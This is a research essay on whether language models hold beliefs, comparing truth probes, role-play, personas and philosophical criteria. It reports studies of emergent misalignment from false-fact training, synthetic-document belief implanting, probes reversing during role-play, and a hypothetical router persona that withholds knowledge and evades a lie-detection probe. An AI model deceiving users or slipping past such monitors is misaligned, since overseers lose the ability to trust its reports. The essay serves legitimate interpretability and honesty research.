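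They then trained separate models, each on one false fact about current events, and used a truth probe to measure how far each model still ranked the true version above the false one. All the models stated the false version when asked, but those that still represented the truth more strongly were more misaligned. The correlation across facts was 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another. They also trained models on the same false facts embedded in a coherent story about a world where the facts were true. These models came to believe the false versions more deeply and, for 11 of the 12 facts, were less misaligned than models that had only learned to assert them.

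These results are compatible with those of Sturgeon and colleagues, because the two teams probed different claims. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured belief in the claims they had trained the model on, while Sturgeon and colleagues measured belief in claims about history unrelated to the medical training. A model could still disbelieve its bad medical advice while representing the denial of an atrocity as less false than before. But if misalignment often comes from asserting what one doesn't believe, a misaligned model is a poor example of a speaker who believes what it says.

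Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also found that two measures of belief disagreed. After training on very wrong answers, a model still gave the true answer a higher probability in multiple-choice questions, while the truth probe got worse at separating the true answer from the wrong one. They call this internal inconsistency, but it could equally be a reason to doubt that both measures track belief.

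*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) offers another account, in which misaligned training gives the model a character's dispositions and leaves its general abilities intact. On that account, the misaligned model is also playing a role, but a nastier one that it can't easily drop. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on how lasting the change is. In its first experiments, a few well-behaved examples removed the misalignment almost at once, which should have been harder if the model had acquired a new worldview. The internal measurements also showed no consistent sign of when a model became misaligned.

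### A conversation that reverses the probe

Sturgeon's role-playing models say false things that the probe still marks as false. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, January 2026) seems to have found the opposite. The study tracked a probe's outputs in Gemma 3 27B during long dialogues.

They made contrast pairs from yes-or-no questions and recorded the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". To summarise a set of questions they added up

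φ(correct answer) − φ(wrong answer)

where φ is the probe's score. If the correct answer to a question scores 2 and the wrong one −2, it contributes 4 to this margin. If the scores become −1 and 1, it contributes −2. A negative total means that the probe has reversed its verdict. The subtraction also cancels any change that affects both answers equally, such as the general fall that Sturgeon and colleagues saw.

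In the first experiment, the researchers trained a probe on ordinary science questions, and it cleanly separated right answers from wrong ones. They then told the model that it was opposite day, when every answer should be reversed, and showed it two examples. The probe's classifications reversed too. It had apparently learned to detect which answer the assistant was supposed to give, which is normally the true one, so calling it a truth probe would have been misleading. From then on, the researchers also trained their probes on opposite-day questions, so that only a direction that tracked the truth in both settings would succeed.

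The improved probe still reversed in ordinary conversation. In one dialogue, the assistant begins by explaining the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. The table shows how often the model itself answered correctly, before and after two of the dialogues:

| Questions | No conversation | After the chakras dialogue | After a dialogue on machine consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|
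| General science | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% | – |
| The model's own consciousness | 86.4% | – | 36.4% |

The probe followed the same pattern. Its margin stayed roughly the same for general questions and became negative for questions about the topic under discussion. (The chakras questions are the better test, because it is debatable whether "no" is the correct answer when someone asks a model about its experiences.)

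Several further experiments suggest role-play rather than persuasion. The researchers had copied the dialogues from elsewhere and presented them as if Gemma had written its part, but a conversation Gemma actually took part in had similar effects. When two characters argued for and against machine consciousness, the probe's output switched back and forth with the speaker. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun, clearly presented as fiction, had very little effect. When the model criticised its own behaviour at a user's request after the chakras dialogue, the margin recovered substantially but didn't become positive again. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations fit the part the model is playing, and that changes in them shouldn't be read as changes in its knowledge or beliefs.

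So both teams think they have observed role-play, but in one case the truth probe kept its verdicts and in the other it reversed them. Their experiments differ in several ways:

| | Historical personas | Long conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B |
| What sets the role | a prompt, a biography or training | the dialogue so far |
| Whether the context argues for the false claims | mostly not | yes |
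| What the probe reads | a statement standing alone | the assistant's answer to a question |
| What the probe learned from | plain statements | questions with answers, some from opposite day |

The third row probably matters a great deal. A prompt that tells a model it is Darwin never mentions the aether, whereas the chakras dialogue contains pages of argument for the claims that the questions test. Nobody in the dialogue had discussed Lampinen's general questions either, and those questions kept their scores. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) likewise found that relevant context usually changes a model's truth directions more than random context does.

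The fourth row may matter as much. A "Yes" from the assistant has a particular speaker, and whether it is the right answer depends on that speaker's role, whereas a statement on its own has no obvious speaker. A probe that has learned to ignore opposite day might still detect what the current speaker would accept.

*Believe It or Not* helps to rule out the simplest explanation, that Llama and Gemma differ, because it used Llama 3.3 70B, the same model as the historical personas. For each of 24 false facts, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the true figure is 350°F), the researchers wrote 20 system prompts designed to convince the model and kept the most effective. A standard truth probe then mostly classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false. So prompts written to convince the model can reverse a probe's classifications in Llama too. But this probe was also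 applied to answers to questions in chat format, so it isn't clear whether the persuasion or the format was responsible. Researchers could test this by having the Darwin persona argue for the aether through a long conversation, then scoring the claim both as a plain statement and as his answer to a question.

Until somebody does this, the two studies are compatible. Neither supports a general rule that role-play preserves a model's representation of truth or that role-play changes it. Lampinen's results are more worrying for lie detectors, because the probe failed on the claims a user would want checked. CCS probes did even worse, with many scoring below chance on general questions after a conversation, although the researchers had kept only those that were at least 90% accurate on general questions without one.

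### How deep does a belief go?

A probe's output can change permanently or only while a prompt is present, and it would be odd to call both a change of belief. *Believe It or Not* therefore proposes three measures of what it calls belief depth. A deeply held belief affects related tasks and reasoning (generality), survives scrutiny and argument (robustness), and is represented internally like a fact the model genuinely knows.

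The researchers tested generality with tasks such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. To test robustness, they either told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense, or had a second model argue with it for four turns. They compared three ways of implanting a fact: the persuasive prompts, a direct edit to the model's weights, and fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the false fact were true.

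The direct edits did badly throughout. The prompts did well on generality and on the standard truth probe, but models often abandoned the claim under pressure. The synthetic documents produced the deepest beliefs. For most facts, these models held their position in debate, tried to persuade their opponent, and used the false fact in calculations only distantly related to it. Having one of these models think for longer before answering made almost no difference.

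The result for prompts is important for interpreting Lampinen's reversals. A context can make a false claim look true to a probe while the model remains ready to drop it. It would be sensible to suspect the same of the chakras dialogue, where a single request for a review undid much of the change. (An instruction to answer from common sense is also a new prompt, so the model may be obeying the latest instruction rather than revealing what it thought all along.)

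Even training on the synthetic documents did not reliably instill claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but it identified the law as false when the researchers showed it a text asserting the law and asked what was wrong. The question of whether the model believes the law may have no good answer, since its response is stable in each setting.

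The third measure is also hard to interpret. In a stricter test on a smaller Llama model, the researchers looked for any direction that would separate the implanted falsehoods from true statements, including implanted true ones. They found one that identified most of the falsehoods and missed only the most plausible, including every claim about events after the model's training data ended. They warn against concluding that the model represented the identified claims as false, because the direction partly tracked how normal a text seems, and the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise. A belief may have a distinctive representation just because the model acquired it in an unusual way.

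Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by a tag that stated its fact. They wanted a single model that would believe any fact in the tag, even one it had never seen, as if it had always known it. On simple questions about new facts, the share of responses that acted on the fact without mentioning the tag rose from 9% in the original model to 86% after training on 10,000 facts.

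They decoded the activations into words and counted terms such as "false" and "mistaken". In the original model, these terms came up often when the tag contained a false fact, but in the trained model they came up no more often for false facts than for true ones. However, the trained model backed down more easily under pressure from a user than models trained on one false fact at a time.

Sutradhar and Roger also tried rewarding the model for acting on the fact and never mentioning the tag. Its scores improved, but they warn that this training makes the scores harder to trust, because the model may only have learned not to mention where the fact came from. The same warning applies to any measure of belief that developers use as a training target.

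The paper defines belief as behaving as if the fact were true. By that definition, the trained model can believe that New York City is the capital of Canada while its prompt contains a tag stating it, and stop believing it when the tag is removed, with no change to its weights. The belief then belongs to the network and the tag together, so anyone who wants to know what the network believes by itself still has to decide which prompt, if any, to leave in place.

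## Who or what would hold the model's own beliefs?

One network can run thousands of conversations at once. In one it answers as the default assistant and denies that there is an aether. In another its prompt says that it is Darwin, and it affirms one. Anyone who asks what "the model" believes about the aether has to say whether they mean the network, one of the conversations or one of the characters. Philosophers and AI researchers have defended each of these answers, and they call for different evidence:

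| Possible believer | Evidence that it holds a belief | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| The trained network, across all contexts | A representation that keeps the same content whoever is speaking, and that the network uses | Every candidate representation changes with the role |
| The assistant persona | A representation that stays fixed and guides the answers whenever the assistant speaks | The assistant's views shift from one conversation to the next |
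| A single conversation | Content that carries over from turn to turn, even if other conversations differ | Content that flips within the conversation for no reason |
| A character | Ascribing the belief predicts the text better than any simpler description | The prompt, or the beliefs of whoever plays the character, predicts it just as well |

The choice of believer changes how to interpret the probe that reversed its classifications during Lampinen's chakras dialogue. If the network holds the beliefs, the reversal suggests that the probe wasn't detecting one, but if the conversation holds them, the probe may have been right both before and after the reversal.

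### The network

The network is the obvious candidate, because anything a character knows must come from the network's weights or the prompt. Goldstein and Levinstein look for a mind at this level in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, asking whether language models have internal representations and dispositions to act. Some probing results also favour the network, since probes could usually still read the truth when a model spoke as Bob or Darwin. But they seemed able to read Bob's errors too, so for a representation to count as the network's belief, the network would also have to use it.

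Murray Shanahan and two colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2023 that a language model's behaviour is "role play all the way down", because the network that plays the roles has no beliefs of its own. In one of their examples, which Berger and Dung (2026) discuss in *Mask or Mind?*, a prompt tells a chatbot to sell cars for more than they are worth, and the network's weights encode the true values. If the chatbot asks $8,000 for a car worth $5,000, Shanahan and colleagues ascribe the belief in the lower figure and the intention to deceive only to the salesman it plays, much as we say that Hamlet, and not the actor, believed he was stabbing Claudius. On their view, the actor differs from the network in also having beliefs of his own.

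A printed price guide also encodes what cars are worth, and it has no beliefs. But the guide doesn't use its figures, while a network that reliably outputs asking prices above a car's true value has to use that value. This makes the network's stored value a better candidate for a belief, though it doesn't settle whether the belief is the network's or the salesman's.

Shanahan has since softened the position. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) he explains that he wanted to discourage careless comparisons with humans and wasn't taking a metaphysical position on belief. A simple chatbot can't look to see whether a pot is full of water, but he thinks the word "belief" needs less caution as developers add cameras and robot bodies. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) he likewise considers literal talk of belief more legitimate for agents that can consult the outside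 world. If he is right, the believer is the whole agent, including its camera, and a probe on the network reads only part of it.

Berger and Dung suggest testing the claim that everything is role-play by checking whether every candidate for a belief or desire changes its content with the active character. If they all do, that supports the claim, but a plausible candidate that stays the same counts against it. They cite a probe for a model's task preferences that responded strongly to mathematics when the assistant was speaking and to writing phishing emails when an "evil" character was. They also cite Lampinen's reversals. The Darwin results count against the claim, at least for light roles, so the evidence from this test is still mixed.

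### The Assistant

Many users would say they are talking to Claude or ChatGPT, meaning the helpful character and not the weights. Marks and colleagues agree. In their persona selection model, the traits of this character, the Assistant, largely explain how the finished product behaves. They think it is sensible to attribute beliefs to the Assistant, as we do to people in stories, even if it would be a mistake to attribute them to the network.

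But their account still relies on the network's beliefs. Berger and Dung quote their advice for predicting an AI assistant, which is to ask what the Assistant would do "according to the beliefs of the posttrained LLM simulating the Assistant". Marks and colleagues also rely on the network's beliefs to explain strange mistakes. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known better. To tell which, we need to know what the author believes. Marks and colleagues think that when an assistant miscounts the letters in "strawberry", the network itself probably doesn't know the answer.

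Proponents of the persona selection model could reply that the network's "beliefs" are only the information it uses to write the character. But a network has information about what many speakers think, and this reply doesn't settle which of that information is the network's own view of the world. The persona selection model doesn't address that question.

How much this matters depends on how much agency the network has apart from the Assistant, and Marks and colleagues are undecided about that. At one extreme, the network is a "shoggoth", named after a fictional monster, that plays the Assistant for alien purposes of its own. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. In between, a simple mechanism called a "router" chooses which persona speaks.

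Their example of a router poses a problem for lie detection. Suppose a network can simulate one persona whose knowledge ends in 2025 and another whose knowledge ends in 2020, and developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate the better-informed persona lying. Or it could learn to switch to the other persona whenever somebody mentions those Olympics, and that persona's denial would be honest. In the second case, a probe that read the active persona's beliefs would find no lie, even though the network contains the answer and withholds it from the user.

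Marks and colleagues also report an experiment that affects how we should read evidence that a belief belongs to the network. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a user's message about a coin flip. If the coin landed heads, the model would work out the odds of rolling a seven with two dice. If it landed tails, the model would write a program for poisoning a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the version without post-training typically gave each about half the probability. The Assistant's preferences had apparently affected text in the user's voice. The network may have acquired the preference itself, or the Assistant may "leak" into other characters. If beliefs leak in the same way, a representation that stays fixed across several roles could still be the Assistant's.

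On a rival view, the Assistant doesn't believe anything. *Fictionalism about Personas*, a 2026 conference paper, contrasts three accounts. Realists hold that a model really has its persona's mental states, simulationists hold that it simulates the persona, and fictionalists hold that the persona is a fictional character the model generates. The paper argues that realism can't explain how training would produce the mental states, and that simulationism raises hard conceptual questions if we take it literally. Fictionalism avoids both problems, since we can say that Sherlock Holmes believes the butler did it without looking for a mind that contains the belief.

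A good practical lesson from this view is to keep properties of the model separate from properties of its characters. The argument from training is less convincing because, as Herrmann and Levinstein pointed out, training on prediction could reward belief-like states as a means of predicting well. Calling the Assistant fictional also doesn't settle what its author believes. Conan Doyle had many beliefs that Holmes lacked, and readers couldn't learn them from what Holmes said alone.

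The Assistant may also be too unstable to have one set of beliefs. Berger and Dung describe research that found an activation direction for the Assistant and tracked it through conversations. The persona persisted while models helped with code and writing, but tended to drift in philosophical or emotional conversations. So a probe for the Assistant's beliefs should be more dependable when the model is helping with code than in those conversations.

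### Does Qwen3-32B predict Qwen3?

If a network merely predicts what its Assistant would say, it could know things that the Assistant doesn't. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tests this on an open model from Alibaba. According to the "predictor" hypothesis, the network works out what the Qwen3 persona would say, including any mistakes it expects Qwen3 to make. According to the "just-persona" hypothesis, there is no separate predictor behind the persona, and the model uses everything the network knows to pursue Qwen3's values.

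To separate the two, the researchers taught the model that Qwen3 holds a false belief. For each false claim, such as that chlorine gas is safe for humans, they generated about 20,000 documents saying that Qwen3 wrongly believes it, and trained the model on these together with ordinary web pages. They then asked the model 16 questions, half about what Qwen3 believes and half about the subject itself. In four conditions, a system prompt told the model that it was Qwen3 (in a short or a long version), that it was Claude, or that it should role-play Qwen3. The fifth condition had no system prompt.

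| | Told it is Qwen3 | Told it is Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | says the gas is safe | says the gas is harmful |
| Just-persona | says the gas is harmful | says the gas is harmful |
| Training has simply changed what the network believes | says the gas is safe | says the gas is safe |

Without the Claude prompt as a control, nobody could tell whether a network is imitating Qwen3's error or has come to share it.

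The results fell between the hypotheses. For most harmless errors, such as a mistake about the role of lipoic acid in metabolism, the model gave the false answer most often when asked to role-play Qwen3, less often when told that it was Qwen3, and less often still when told that it was Claude. It was much less likely to adopt dangerous errors, such as the claim that the poisonous compound nickel carbonyl forms only at industrial temperatures. When the researchers put the documents in the prompt instead of training the model on them, the model accepted that Qwen3 held the false belief but didn't act on that belief.

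There were exceptions. The model hardly adopted one harmless error about haemoglobin. It asserted that the Great Wall of China is visible from space as often under the Claude prompt as under the Qwen3 prompts, perhaps because that misconception was already familiar.

Another test used facts that Qwen3 would not know, instead of errors. The researchers trained the model on facts from 2025, such as Mark Carney's election win in Canada, and on the fact that Qwen3's knowledge ends in October 2024. A model that faithfully predicts Qwen3 should therefore decline to answer questions about 2025.

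| System prompt | Declined because of the cutoff date |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Claude | 2% |
| Qwen3, short | 5% |
| Qwen3, long | 6% |
| Role-play Qwen3 | 17% |

Before the model had learned the facts, it declined to answer between 36% and 56% of the time. So once the network had learned who had won, its persona nearly always had access to that information too.

The researchers conclude that Qwen3-32B behaves like a predictor to some extent but is mostly well described as just Qwen3. They call this a negative result because they had thought a much stronger effect plausible. Even the modest effect could be obedience rather than prediction, since the model may read "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to behave like the Qwen3 in the documents. The researchers propose training the identity into the model so that no prompt is needed. They also note that the dangerous claims may have been less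 plausible than the harmless ones, and that it is odd for a user to paste in many documents about the model and then ask about their subject.

The experiment scored only answers. Where the two prompts produced different answers, the network evidently still had the correct one, since it gave that answer under the Claude prompt. A truth probe could show whether the network also represents the claim as false while it answers as Qwen3. If it does, the network and the Assistant are different believers, at least on that point. Where both prompts produced the same answer, it hardly matters whether we attribute the belief to the network or to the Assistant.

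### The conversation

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads". He reaches this answer by rejecting three others, which Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, summarises:

- The model is a set of numbers, and it does nothing until hardware runs it.
- A particular machine serves many users at once, and a conversation can move to another machine without anyone noticing.
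- A "virtual instance" is one model running a conversation across several machines. But a company can switch models halfway through, and the user still seems to be talking to the same someone.
- A thread is a series of processing steps, each of which receives the conversation so far. It survives all these changes.

According to Chalmers, a thread has quasi-beliefs. A system quasi-believes something if we would ascribe that belief to it under an appropriate scheme for interpreting behaviour. Interpretationists define belief this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only to introduce a new word and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. He grants that they are "cheap", in a passage that Congdon quotes. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape.

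If the thread is the believer, answers in two conversations can conflict without either misrepresenting what "the model" thinks. A researcher would check whether what a probe reads persists through one conversation and affects later answers, but wouldn't require it to match other conversations. A probe works on the activations of one network, so if a company moves a conversation to a different network, the same believer continues, but the old probe can't read it.

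Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman also treat each conversation as an agent, but they hold that the beliefs that best explain its behaviour are real beliefs rather than quasi-beliefs. According to Berger and Dung, Goldstein and Lederman choose between rival ascriptions by a combination of how accurate, precise and tractable the predictions are. Goldstein compares beliefs with tectonic plates, which exist because the best theory of geology needs them. As with other forms of interpretationism, failing to find the beliefs with probes wouldn't refute the ascription.

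Most philosophers don't accept that behaviour is enough for belief, as Chalmers acknowledges. Lederman and Mahowald have an argument for readers who are merely unsure. When a language model introduces a new name and uses it to refer to something, beliefs and intentions explain this more easily than the details of its computation do. Anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should therefore become more confident that models have beliefs. Suppose you give interpretationism a probability of 0.3, and think models have beliefs with probability 0.5 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. Your overall probability is

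0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22

If the evidence about names raises the 0.5 to 0.9 and changes nothing else, the total becomes 0.34. The argument is sound, but it can't raise a sceptic's estimate by much.

Congdon objects that quasi-beliefs are too easy to overturn. If you tell a model to act as a villain, its quasi-beliefs "invert instantly", which looks more like a prediction tied to its context than a psychological state. An instruction that opens the conversation isn't a problem, because it starts a thread with different beliefs. The objection is more serious in the middle of a conversation, because people usually change their minds in response to evidence or argument, and an order to play a villain is neither.

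An interpretationist can answer that the villain's statements were never the thread's beliefs. While the role lasts, what the model says fits both "It has changed its mind" and "It is pretending". The difference should show when the user asks the model to stop, because only a model that was pretending should go straight back to its old view. Lampinen's chakras dialogue falls between the two, because a request for self-criticism undid much of the reversal but not all of it.

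### Characters without a player

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that the lasting conversation partner is an illusion. One reply may come from a data centre in Vancouver and the next from Virginia, and only the text of the conversation connects them. Keeling and Street (2026) reply, in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, that the character is a pattern in the exchange between user and model, not something inside any of the machines. On their view, the character is real in Dennett's sense if ascribing beliefs to it is the most efficient way to predict the exchange.

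This test could easily count too many things as having minds, so they try it on a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum a rambling bard. Callum can predict the queen's next move from what she believes and wants, and he could never do it from Roberta's brain activity. The queen still has no mind of her own, because Roberta's wish to keep the game going, together with her ideas about the queen, predicts the same moves. This explanation needs only the two players' minds, instead of four for the players and their characters, and it also predicts what happens when somebody steps out of character.

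The castaway's volleyball in the film *Cast Away* fails for another reason. If a second castaway joined him, the two would have no reason to agree about what the ball was thinking, because nothing it did could correct them. A chatbot's character "answers back", so two users with the same wrong theory of it would be surprised by the same replies.

If the network were like Roberta, the Assistant would still be like the queen, so Keeling and Street have to argue that the network has no mind. Their reasons are rather weak. One is that many copies of a network, or several different networks, may produce a single conversation. Yet they also hold that a character survives a move from one copy to an exact duplicate, and a defender of the network can say the same about the network. Their other reason comes from the persona selection model's evidence. When given "Please write me a poem about cats"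 outside the chat format, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the text as a fragment of a computer file. That is good evidence against hidden goals but little evidence about beliefs, since a system with many true beliefs and a habit of continuing documents might do exactly the same.

If the network turned out to have stable beliefs that it used in every role, the reasoning about the game would count against the characters having beliefs of their own. We could then explain the Darwin character's remarks about the aether by what the network believes about Darwin, without assuming that the character has beliefs too.

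They accept two limits. A character that exists only as a possibility in the weights has no mind until a conversation brings it out. (So if a model isn't playing Aristotle, a direction that tracks his opinions carries information about him but doesn't represent anyone's belief.) Some roles are also too thin to have a mind. If the whole prompt is "You are a pirate", the instruction and the model's tendency to continue text may explain every "Arr" without the pirate having any beliefs.

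Their believer also differs from a thread. They think a new character may replace the old one when a user suddenly "jailbreaks" a model, getting it to drop its trained restraints. The thread continues, because the conversation history does. If a probe's reading reversed at that point, it would mean that the thread's beliefs had changed if the thread is the believer, or that the two characters had disagreed all along if the characters are.

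### Which of these views conflict?

Berger and Dung sort accounts of role-play by three questions: whose beliefs are useful for explaining the output (interpretation), what happens inside the model (mechanism), and whether all of the model's behaviour is role-play or only some of it (generality). They apply the scheme to the first three rows below, and it extends naturally to the others.

| View | Interpretation: whose beliefs? | Mechanism | Generality |
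|---|---|---|---|
| Shanahan and colleagues (2023) | The character's | Next-token prediction, no mental states | All role-play |
| Marks and colleagues | The character's | Representations of the character's mental states; undecided about the network's own | Undecided |
| Situational role-play | The model's own in some situations | Different processes for acting and for role-play | Some role-play |
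| Chalmers | The thread's | No commitment | A role the thread never drops is no longer a role |
| Goldstein and Lederman | The conversation's | No particular representations needed | Depends on which ascription predicts best |
| Keeling and Street | The character's, within a conversation | The network has no mind | Depends on how rich the character is |

Several of the disputes are smaller than they seem. Chalmers would ascribe much the same states to a given conversation as Goldstein and Lederman would, but they differ over whether to call those states beliefs. Keeling and Street agree with the 2023 version of Shanahan's view that the network believes nothing and that talk of the character's beliefs is useful, but they think this usefulness is enough to make the beliefs real. Measuring activations could not settle that disagreement, because it is about what belief is.

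Whether a network has beliefs of its own, apart from those of the roles it plays, is a separate question. On the situational view, which Berger and Dung find implicit in much research on deception, it sometimes acts on such beliefs. Shanahan held in 2023 that it has none, and Keeling and Street take the same position. Probes can help by showing whether a representation persists when the role changes and still affects what the model does.

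A model that role-plays a character well enough resembles a system that really holds the character's beliefs, both internally and in its behavior. Berger and Dung admit that it isn't obvious how to tell whether activations represent a model's own belief or its character's. They suggest looking for an internal marker of role-playing itself. If a model deceives someone while the marker is absent, the deception is more likely to be the model's own. But they build on work that identifies characters by prompting models to play them, and a model with no such prompt may still be playing the Assistant.

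## How far does charity narrow the choice?

Suppose a researcher finds a direction that separates true statements from false ones and wants to know whether it encodes a belief, regardless of whose. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree, and the better a representation does on all four, the more useful they think it is to call it a belief. They accept that language models may contain no representation that does well enough to be called one.

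### Four criteria and their tests

A representation is accurate if a probe's readings from it are mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer. When the readings are probabilities, researchers can grade them with a scoring rule under which reporting the probability one actually holds does best on average. One such rule penalizes a reading by its squared distance from the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0. For a true statement, the penalty is 0.01 for a reading of 0.9 and 0.16 for a reading of 0.6.

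The researchers' choice of questions matters. Someone interpreting a foreign speaker starts by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining or whether there are chairs in the room, not about monetary policy. Herrmann and Levinstein want researchers to start similarly, with settled facts that the model probably learned in training. This excludes free will, Keynesian economics and the benefits of multivitamins, although people want to know what models think about them.

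Coherence means that the readings obey logic or the laws of probability. They should also be the same for paraphrases, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". The probe should also work on sentences joined with "and" or "or". Researchers can test all this without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the readings for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1.

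Uniformity requires that the same way of reading the representation work across subjects, so researchers train a probe on some subjects and test it on others. If truth lay along one line for both cities and numbers but pointed in opposite directions, researchers would need two decoding rules, and the representation would do badly on uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement and expect it to become easier to meet. For example, probes work better at later layers for logically complex sentences, and a theory that predicted the right layer for each sentence could restore uniformity.

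Finally, the model has to use the representation as one uses a belief, to work out what to write. Researchers test this by changing the representation. If they push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", the model should give worse answers about umbrellas.

The accuracy criterion comes from Davidson's assumption that a speaker's beliefs are mostly true, without which interpretation can't start. Coherence also comes from theories of interpretation, since Davidson and Lewis both treated it as a condition for ascribing any beliefs. The use criterion comes instead from the idea, central to decision theory, that beliefs guide action, and uniformity comes from researchers' need to read beliefs on subjects where they don't already know the answer.

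### Truth or reasonableness?

Lewis would have objected to accuracy as the standard, since his version of charity expects a subject to make the mistakes we would have made with the same evidence and training. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that reasonableness may be philosophically the more attractive standard. Developers control everything a model reads, so they could give it only false text, and it would then have very inaccurate beliefs without having reasoned badly.

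They still prefer accuracy, partly because researchers can look up whether a statement is true, whereas it is hard to say which falsehoods a system ought to believe after reading most of the good text on the internet. They also prefer it because they think true beliefs explain a system's success better than merely reasonable ones do.

The first reason is convincing for the models that most people use. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that reasonableness might be the better standard for a model trained on specially selected text. If a model trained only on books printed before 1500 had a belief about the Sun, for example, the belief would probably be false, and a researcher who insisted on accuracy would reject the right representation.

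The second reason is weaker, because a language model succeeds by predicting text. To continue a flat-earther's blog post, a model has to be right about what flat-earthers say, and a true belief about the shape of the Earth won't help much. So a record of a speaker's opinions also explains part of the model's success.

Herrmann and Levinstein say that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone, since properties other than truth can pass either test. For example, a record of what is true in some merely possible world would be coherent. They hope the criteria will work better together.

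### Do language models meet the criteria?

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied the criteria most directly, in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They trained linear probes, with controls, on single attention heads and on the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to.

Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour, which is evidence of use. Mendozza and Søgaard found only moderate coherence, which they measured with calibrated probes (a reading of 0.8 should be right about 80% of the time) and by testing probes across datasets. Probes trained on varied data found directions that stayed consistent across subjects. The results were most encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have attitudes such as belief on some standard philosophical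 accounts, including a minimal functionalism, which counts a state as a belief because of what it does.

None of these four findings compares a model's view with a persona's. Each could be true of a direction that carries the Assistant's opinion, or the opinion of informed people in general. The uniformity result has a further weakness, because a probe trained on varied data can work everywhere by summing several narrower features.

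### Three rivals that pass

Three candidates are especially hard to separate: the model's own belief; the view of a well-informed speaker whom the model simulates, such as the Assistant or a present-day astronomer; and informed common opinion, meaning what people who have looked into a question generally think. The table shows how well each should do and whether evidence or argument supports that verdict.

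| Criterion | The model's own belief | A well-informed simulated speaker | Informed common opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Passes if the model has learned the facts (argument) | Passes, because the speaker knows them too (argument) | Passes, because informed people supply the labels (argument) |
| Coherence | Mostly passes if the model reasons well (argument) | Passes if the speaker is consistent (argument) | Passes if it is an average of coherent opinions, though a majority verdict can fail (argument) |
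| Uniformity | Unclear, since truth directions often change with the subject (mixed evidence about truth-like features) | Passes if the model represents the speaker's views on all subjects alike (argument) | Passes if the model represents opinion on all subjects alike (argument) |
| Use | Passes, or it would hardly be a belief (argument) | Passes, because a persona's opinions affect what a model defends (evidence) | Probably passes, because common opinion helps to predict text (argument) |

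The first column contains little evidence, although researchers have often shown that some truth-like direction is accurate, fairly coherent and effective in steering. Such a result supports whichever candidate the direction carries. It would be evidence about the model's own belief only if we already knew that the direction carried that belief.

The evidence in the bottom row comes from the historical personas of Sturgeon and colleagues. When a user challenged them, the fine-tuned personas defended 14.2% of the false claims the character would have accepted, but only 0.5% of the false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected. After the heavier character training, Llama's figures were 62% and 13.5%. All of these claims are false by modern standards, so the difference must come from the character's opinion or something that goes with it, such as how natural the error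 sounds in that character's voice.

The criteria exclude many other candidates. A detector of likely text fails on negated sentences, and a detector that works only for cities fails the uniformity criterion. Together, the criteria exclude any rival that fails at least one of them, but these three rivals could pass all four.

### Does use help?

Requiring that a model use the information a probe finds should at least exclude information that the model stores and then ignores. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026), probes could read how expert a model took its audience to be, but steering along the direction they found didn't change the text as expected. The paper concludes that the model encodes the audience's expertise without acting on it. But the probe may instead have found a direction that correlates with the one the model uses, since two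 probes that classify equally well can differ greatly in their effects.

Herrmann and Levinstein require that a representation do more than affect the model's output. The model must also use it in a way appropriate for belief. They explain why this is hard to check by comparing belief with grammatical number. After the word "People", a model predicts "are", and if a researcher changes the stored number from plural to singular, it should predict "is". A belief has no single effect like this, because an honest speaker and a liar use the same belief to say opposite things.

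This difference suggests a stricter test. Ask a model which is bigger, 75 or 50, once with an instruction to tell the truth and once with an instruction to lie. Then change a candidate representation and see what happens to each answer:

| Instruction | Answer with no change | If a belief now marks "75 is bigger" as false | If a planned answer is now "50" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 75 | 50 | 50 |
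| Lie | 50 | 75 | 50 |

Suppose a researcher steers a model while it plays a character who is lying. The character tells the truth by accident if the steering has changed a belief, but says the same thing as before if it has only changed a planned answer. The test can therefore distinguish a belief from a plan to say something, which an ordinary steering experiment with honest answers cannot do. But it can't distinguish the network's belief from the lying character's, because the character's lies also depend on what the character believes.

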